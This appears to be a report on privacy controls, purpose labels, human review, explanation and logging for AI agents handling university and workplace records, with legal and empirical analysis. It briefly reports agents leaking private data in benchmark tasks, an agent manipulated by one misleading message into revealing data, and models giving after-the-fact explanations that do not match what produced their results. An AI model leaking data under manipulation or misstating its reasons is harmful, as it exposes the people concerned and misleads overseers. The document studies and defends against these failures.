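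The rule must also specify who can authorise a release. Zhou and Zhang describe a source that may answer only "yes" or "no" to whether a draft has approval for release outside the organisation. The answer contains almost no information, but it determines whether confidential data leave the organisation. Even when the format of an answer is tightly restricted, it is therefore still necessary to check that the source has authority to give it.

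Summaries can obscure this authority. If an agent condenses a doctor's letter and the disability office's approval into "extra time confirmed and approved", a later agent cannot tell who approved what. Zhou and Zhang suggest linking each statement in a summary to its evidence and recording which decisions that evidence may influence, but they list this as an open problem.

### Memory and messages

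The same labels can protect what an agent remembers. The tutoring agent could save Ines's remark about her depression with the label "tutoring" and an expiry date at the end of term. A later search for withdrawal cases would then skip the remark.

Navaie recommends such labels in *From Rights to Runtime*, and argues that deleting a memory should also delete everything made from it, including transcripts, summaries, *embeddings* (the lists of numbers that software uses to search text by meaning), and copies held by other companies' tools. The user should get a receipt only after all of these deletions are confirmed. Backups are harder to change, so Navaie would let the software remove the data from them later, or whenever someone restores one.

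Navaie proposes a gate for messages that leave the system. For each tool call, it checks whether the use is compatible with the declared purpose, whether the purpose needs these fields, and whether the data may go to this destination. In the paper's example, an agent booking a trip may send a hotel the city, dates and type of room. If the call also includes a passport number, the gate removes the number and lets the rest through. It blocks the whole call if there is no rule for that purpose and destination, or if the agent tries to send a field that the rule does not mention.

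A gate that checks each message separately can miss what several messages reveal together. A landlord might learn from one email that Ines gets a hardship grant, and from another that the grant ends in January. Zhou and Zhang mention a system called GAAP that records disclosures across tasks, so later checks could take earlier messages into account. An extension of CaMeL sends trusted instructions and data between agents through separate channels, so the receiving agent can use a student's note without treating a sentence in it as an instruction.

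### Whether models can judge what to share

Fixed purposes cannot cover every situation, and people usually decide what to share without consulting a list. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's account of these judgements, *contextual integrity*, holds that privacy depends on whether information moves in a way that fits the setting it came from, not on whether it is secret. Whether it fits depends on who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is and the terms on which it passes. Ines's doctor can properly share her diagnosis with a specialist in confidence. If the specialist passes the same diagnosis to her landlord, the recipient and the terms are wrong.

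A capable language model might apply such norms more sensibly than a table of labels. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems*, want this judgement to become part of an agent's reasoning. In their example, a senior manager and a junior analyst both ask for a summary of a financial report. The manager gets figures and clients' names, while the analyst gets a general overview instead of a refusal. Similarly, a tutor who asked why Ines was absent could learn that she had a good reason but not what it was.

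PrivacyLens, a 2024 benchmark by Shao and colleagues, gave models tasks such as writing an email with access to a user's private information. GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in about 26% of cases and Llama 3 70B in about 39%, even when instructed to protect privacy. The models did better when the researchers asked them directly whether sharing the information would be appropriate. A model can therefore say that sharing something is inappropriate and still share it during a task, which is a good reason to test what agents actually send. The leak rates are a poor guide to current models, because the models tested are now two years old.

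An agent's judgement can also fail when someone tries to manipulate it. In a 2024 test, an agent using Google's Gemini Ultra protected 94% of private data, but only 45% after one misleading message. A design called AirGapAgent protected 97% of the data against the same attack. It selects the data that a task needs before the agent talks to anyone else, so the agent never has the rest and cannot reveal it. Selecting the data still takes judgement, but the outside party cannot influence that selection.

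Similarly, Li and colleagues want a separate reasoning engine to handle access control because the main model is open to manipulation, even though they describe access control as a capability of the agent. They propose combining a language model's ability to interpret context with formal rules that people can check. Their position paper doesn't report how well such an engine works.

Meta already combines judgement with fixed limits when employees request data. In another account of its warehouse, Meta (2025) describes an agent that infers why an employee wants to see a restricted table. If a failing program woke an engineer at midnight, for example, a request soon afterwards is probably related to the repair. A language model then decides whether to show a small part of the data. Separate rules check its decision, and a daily budget limits how much each employee can see even if the model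 is wrong.

This could spare staff a lot of form-filling, but it intrudes on their privacy, because the agent infers a purpose by reading the employee's recent tasks, posts and documents. A university that adopted the method would be monitoring its advisers more closely to protect its students. Meta tests the system every day against past requests but does not publish the error rate.

For pooled records, enforcing limits outside the model is the safer default because it works even when the model misjudges a request. The model's judgement is more useful within those limits, for choosing how little to share. Khanzadeh and colleagues point out that an ordinary access rule returns everything the requester is allowed to see, even when less would answer the question. They propose sending a short written answer first and releasing the underlying documents only after the person concerned agrees.

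### Where labels fail

A database applies whatever purposes people give it, even vague ones. If the university labels every field "student success" and every agent declares that purpose, every query complies. A request's vagueness counts against it in Byun's tree only when the data have narrower labels. Someone still has to decide whether a new use is legally compatible with the old one before writing the rule.

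Labels can also be wrong. A column called "age" may hold a person's age, or the number of seconds a computer should keep a temporary file. Meta's *Privacy-Aware Infrastructure in the AI-Native Era* (2026) describes a system in which fixed rules decide about 85% of such cases and a language model handles the unfamiliar 15%, at roughly 400 times the computing cost. The model did not reliably recognise the temporary-file setting until engineers also showed it the relevant code and where the data came from. People review the uncertain cases and any new rule that could weaken protection.

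The most sensitive data are easy to miss because they are rare. Suppose 100 of a university's 10,000 columns contain health data. A classifier that labels every column ordinary is 99% accurate but finds none of the health data. Meta had a milder version of this problem when one of its classifiers scored well overall but missed many examples of a rare sensitive category. Meta now measures how much of each category the classifier finds. Free text is even harder to classify, because a comments column may contain hundreds of notes about timetables and one about a miscarriage.

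Permitted purposes are hardest to attach to inferences, because an inference can be more sensitive than any of its sources. Information-flow control only ensures that an inference is at least as restricted as the data behind it. If lunch and door swipe records are both labelled for "support", an agent's guess from them that Ines is fasting for Ramadan inherits that label. The labels are all correct and the guess passes every check, but nothing marks it as religious data.

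The university could add a rule that treats meal records and door swipes as religious data when an agent combines them. That would protect Ines from the guess that she is fasting, but staff would have to foresee every revealing combination, and a language model can find ones they missed. Staff can more easily control where an agent records a guess. If the tutoring agent can record only "contacted", "no reply" or "asked for help", it has no field in which to write it. The agent could still use the guess to decide whom to contact, and no labelled field would show that it had done so.

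## Human review, explanation and correction

An agent's action can pass every permission check and still rest on a wrong fact or a bad guess. The person affected then has to find out what happened, persuade someone to reconsider the action, and get the error corrected everywhere it has spread. European and British law gives people rights to do this, and some American states are introducing similar rights. In practice, these rights depend on reviewers who have time to think and on logs that show what the agent did.

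### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to face a decision made solely by automated means if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

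The leading ruling is the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) decision in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told the woman her score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

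The Court disagreed and held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman would have had no way to get an explanation, because SCHUFA would have had no duty to give one and the lender would not have known how SCHUFA reached the score. The Court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition, so it applies even if nobody complains.

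Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal commentary, points out that the ruling rests on a factual finding that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. Suppose the Irish university where Ines is spending her third year scores how likely each student is to have abandoned their course, and a committee withdraws 98 of the 100 students with the highest scores. The committee's existence alone would not show that people made the decisions. But the 98 withdrawals would not prove that the committee merely followed the score, since a careful committee would also agree with a very accurate score. Better evidence would be what the committee read about each student and how long it spent.

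The effect on the person must also be significant. The AEPD asks whether a decision could significantly affect someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a prolonged or permanent effect, or exclude or discriminate against them. Withdrawing a student from a course clearly qualifies, while sending an email offering tutoring does not. A low place on a coach's list is harder to classify because a student who misses out on help might fail a term but could seldom show that the ranking caused it.

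### What an explanation must contain

People subject to these decisions can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court explained what this means in a case from Austria, summarised in the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025). A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet later gave the customer information suggesting that her credit was very good.

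The CJEU ruled that the company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that she could understand which of her data it had used and how. Telling her how different data would have changed the result could be enough, but a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not, because neither is concise and intelligible. If a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

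Suppose the Irish university has properly told students that it uses logins to check attendance. Ines received a temporary account when she arrived and kept using it after the university gave her a permanent one. The record-linking software didn't link the two accounts, so her profile shows no logins since 2 October, and in early November an AI agent starts withdrawing her.

A useful explanation would be: "Your permanent account shows no logins since 2 October, and we found no submitted work. A login or submitted work would have stopped this process." Ines would see the mistake at once, but she might miss it if the university sent only a risk score or 40 pages of the agent's tool calls.

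An agent's action is harder to explain than the result of a fixed formula. A language model asked for its reasons afterwards can produce a plausible account that doesn't match what produced the result. To establish that a login would have changed the outcome, the university would have to rerun the case with only that fact changed, probably several times, because agents can give different results on the same case. The university can give a true explanation much more easily if a written rule determines when a withdrawal starts and the agent only gathers the evidence.

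### The UK's new rules

The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with a more permissive version. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. An organisation can generally make such decisions if it has a legal basis and provides safeguards. It must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it.

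Stricter limits remain for sensitive data. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) gives the example of a hospital system that sorts arriving patients by urgency without meaningful human involvement. If Harold's hospital used such a system, it would normally need either his explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and a law that requires or authorises the decision.

The new rules apply to decisions made since 5 February 2026. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6) Regulations 2026* also brought in duties to handle data protection complaints from 19 June.

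The ICO's draft guidance *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) says an explanation must cover the particular decision and not repeat the privacy notice. A reviewer needs the original facts, any new evidence from the person, and the authority to change the result. The organisation has one month to act on a challenge, or up to three if the case is complex. A student could lose most of a term in that time, so a university should suspend the withdrawal while it considers the challenge.

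The consultation on the draft closed in May, but on 13 November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The ICO also asked organisations to submit evidence about agents by 20 November. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the evidence will inform a statutory code, which the ICO will take into account when it enforces the law.

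### The AI Act and American state laws

The EU's AI Act regulates some systems as *high-risk*, whether or not a person makes the final decision. In education, these include systems that decide admissions, evaluate learning or monitor exams for cheating. In employment, they include systems that filter job applications, evaluate workers, or influence promotion and dismissal. An agent that grades applicants would almost certainly be covered. It is less clear whether the Act covers an agent that withdraws absent students, although a university would struggle to argue that withdrawal has nothing to do with access to education.

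The supplier of a high-risk system must design it so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it. The organisation using it must assign trained people with the authority to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell the people it affects that it is being used. Those people can ask for an explanation of the system's role in a significant decision. Systems that only do narrow or preparatory tasks are exempt unless they profile people, so a supplier can't avoid the rules by describing a candidate's score as preparatory.

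These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Until then, Article 22 remains the main protection against automated decisions in the EU.

In California, businesses that already use automated technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with new state rules. The rules cover decisions about jobs, pay, education, housing, lending and healthcare if the technology replaces or substantially replaces a human decision. Human review counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and can change the decision. Businesses must give notice and explain decisions on request. They must also let people opt out, with some exceptions, such as when the business offers an appeal to someone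 who can overturn the result.

Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024, then postponed its start from February to June 2026. In May 2026, before it took effect, the state replaced it with a narrower law that is due to apply from 1 January 2027. Under the new law, organisations that make an adverse decision will have to explain the technology's role and give people a chance to correct wrong data and ask for human review.

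California's rules would not help Ines even if her American university were in California, because they are part of the state's consumer privacy law, which does not cover public universities. Under FERPA, she could ask the university to correct an inaccurate login record and get a hearing if it refused. But FERPA does not let her challenge a decision based on accurate records, so she would have to use the university's own appeal procedure.

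### Does human review work?

All these laws are based on the assumption that a person who reviews a decision may improve it. Experiments suggest that this depends on what the reviewer knows and how easily they can disagree.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%. Both groups were trained specialists looking at the original images, yet wrong suggestions still made them less accurate.

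Hiring decisions show a similar effect. Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people choose between job candidates with recommendations from simulated AI. Without a biased recommendation, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants did too, up to 90% of the time. They were not making real hires, so professional recruiters might take more care.

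People do not always defer to software. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert who gave the same advice. The civil servants took part soon after a scandal over an algorithm used in childcare benefits, which may have made them unusually cautious.

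Review can also improve results. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng and colleagues, 2022) examined four years of decisions in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide which reports about children to investigate. The gap in investigation rates between Black and White children was 9% with the workers' decisions, but would have been 20% if the county had followed its algorithm alone. The workers considered the wider circumstances and allowed for the algorithm's limits. The study was not an experiment, and the workers' effect on accuracy was less clear.

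*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024), a review of 106 experiments, helps to reconcile these findings. It found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Where people alone were better than the AI, however, the combination tended to do better than either. A reviewer is therefore most useful when they know something the agent does not. An officer can add new information by telephoning Ines, but probably not by rereading the profile that misled the agent.

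Human review is often less careful in workplaces than in experiments. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* examined how employers use automated recruitment tools. Most employers said that their managers made the decisions. But when there were many applications, managers concentrated on candidates with high scores and often rejected those with low scores after little or no review. The ICO regards those rejections as solely automated, even though a manager clicked the button. The same recruitment process can therefore involve a human decision about the successful candidate and automated decisions about most of the others.

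### Fifty-six seconds a case

Suppose a reviewer at the Irish university spends five hours a week on ten cases, or half an hour on each. An agent then produces 32 times as many cases, the same increase the University of Arizona reported for its outreach. In the same five hours, the reviewer would have about 56 seconds for each of the 320 cases. Spending half an hour on each would take 160 hours a week, or four people working full time.

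In 56 seconds, the reviewer can check that an email has the right name on it. Telling them to be more careful would not help much, because they don't have time to open the learning platform, notice a second account and telephone the student.

The university could *review only consequential actions*. Suppose 20 of the 320 cases are proposed withdrawals and 300 are emails offering tutoring. The reviewer could spend 12 minutes on each withdrawal, or four hours in total. A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening (Hernström and colleagues, 2025) gives some support for concentrating attention like this. AI directed the riskiest scans to two radiologists and the rest to one, instead of sending every scan to two. Among more than 105,000 women, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and screening found 29% more cancers. The radiologists also had AI marks on the images, so the better results did not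 come only from moving their attention.

Deciding which actions need human review requires considering what the agent can do as well as how serious each action looks. The AEPD describes a minimum security rule under which an agent needs supervision if it reads untrusted material, accesses sensitive data and acts automatically. An agent that answers students' emails from their records does all three, so someone should approve its replies even when most are routine.

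With the remaining hour, the reviewer could *sample the rest*, spending two minutes on each of 30 emails. If 15 of the 300 emails are wrong, the sample has about an 80% chance of including at least one of them. If only three are wrong, the chance is 27%. Sampling is good for finding a common fault, but it leaves most individual mistakes uncorrected. The ICO says that spot checks do not satisfy the right to human intervention, because the affected person must be able to start the review.

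*Delaying irreversible steps* gives that person time to respond. If the university tells Ines about the withdrawal a week before it takes effect, she can say that she has been using another account. This takes the reviewer little effort and brings in someone who knows the facts. Some students will miss the message, particularly those who have stopped using university systems, so the university should also call or text them. Delay is wrong for urgent actions, such as warning Harold about a dangerous drug interaction.

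The reviewer still needs time for appeals. If five of the 20 students object and each appeal takes half an hour, that adds two and a half hours. The university could therefore *cap the volume* by having the agent stop proposing withdrawals once the queue is as long as its reviewers can handle. A cap gives up some of the speed that made the agent attractive. It makes the most sense for withdrawals and very little for tutoring offers, where it would mainly reduce the number of students who get help.

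When people do review a case, the order in which they see the information may also matter. In a study with 199 participants, Buçinca and colleagues (*To Trust or to Think*, 2021) tested designs that made people think before relying on AI, for example by asking for their own answer first. These designs reduced overreliance more than showing an explanation did, though people liked them less. The university could show Ines's recent work to its reviewer before revealing that the agent recommends withdrawal.

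A university would probably do best to combine a delay and a full review for every withdrawal, a cap to protect the time for both, and a review of a sample of the emails. It should also track how often reviewers change a decision. The ICO notes that frequent changes after appeals may indicate a fault in the system. If reviewers almost never change a decision, the university could add a few cases with known errors to the queue to test whether they are really checking.

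### What a log must contain

Neither Ines nor a reviewer can challenge the withdrawal properly unless the university can reconstruct what happened. The log needs at least these entries:

| Entry | In Ines's case | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked | The registrar's officer who set up the weekly check | Who is responsible for starting the task |
| Declared purpose | Confirming that students are still attending | Whether the university could use the logins for this |
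| Data read | No login on the permanent account since 2 October, from Sunday night's copy | Whether the facts were wrong, old or incomplete |
| Model version | The exact model and the instructions it had that day | Whether an update changed the result |
| Action | Status changed to "withdrawal pending", with notices to Ines and the grants office | What the university has to reverse |
| Approver | The officer's name, what the screen showed, and a decision after 40 seconds | Whether the review was meaningful |

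The log should record the values the agent read, or point to a saved copy, because the live record may have changed by the time anyone investigates. It should also record the 40 seconds the officer took and what was on the screen. With only the approver's name, the entry would look the same whether the officer investigated for an hour or clicked without reading.

Ordinary users and the agent should not be able to edit the log, because someone who made a mistake might want to alter it. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*, reports that the regulator is asking organisations about tamper-evident logs, which make any later change detectable.

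Deciding how long to keep a log is difficult because the log copies personal data that the university might otherwise delete. The AI Act's minimum of six months may be too short for a student who learns a year later why they lost a grant. Since October 2025, California's civil rights rules have required employers to keep data from automated employment decisions for four years. The university could keep entries about consequential actions for longer and delete the details of routine emails after a term.

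### Following one correction through the pool

Under the GDPR, Ines can require the university to correct inaccurate data about her. The university must also tell everyone who received the data, including those who received it through the pool, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

Neither system of record contains a mistake, which complicates correcting the *source record*. The learning platform correctly shows logins on one account and none on the other. The error is in the link between the accounts, so the university has to connect them and record that a person confirmed the match. Otherwise the software might separate them again the next time it runs.

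The university then has to correct the *copies*. The warehouse will update at its next refresh, but the university can find and correct saved extracts only if it has recorded where the data went.

The university then has to recalculate the *derived score*. If it does this before correcting the copies, the score will use the old data and be wrong again. It should also check any rankings that used the score, since Ines may have displaced another student who needed a call from a tutor.

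The agent's memory may contain a note such as "Ines has stopped attending and did not reply". Correcting the login field does not change this note, because the two are no longer connected. The ICO reports concerns that one inaccurate item in an agent's memory could affect many later decisions, and warns that agents can spread false information through the tools and databases they use. If the agent copies its note into a new case summary, the error returns to the pooled records and looks like new evidence. The university should therefore pause the agent's work on Ines's case until it has removed the note and any summaries made from it.

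The log is an exception. It should still show that the agent read "no login since 2 October", because that is what happened, but with limits on who can see it and a note that the information was wrong.

Correcting a record cannot recall the messages already sent. Ines has read that she is losing her place, and the grants office may have stopped her November payment. Her American university may have received a copy of the notice and put a hold on her account. The Irish university has to write to both the grants office and the American university, ask them to undo what they did, and check that they have, because correcting her attendance record will not lift the hold.
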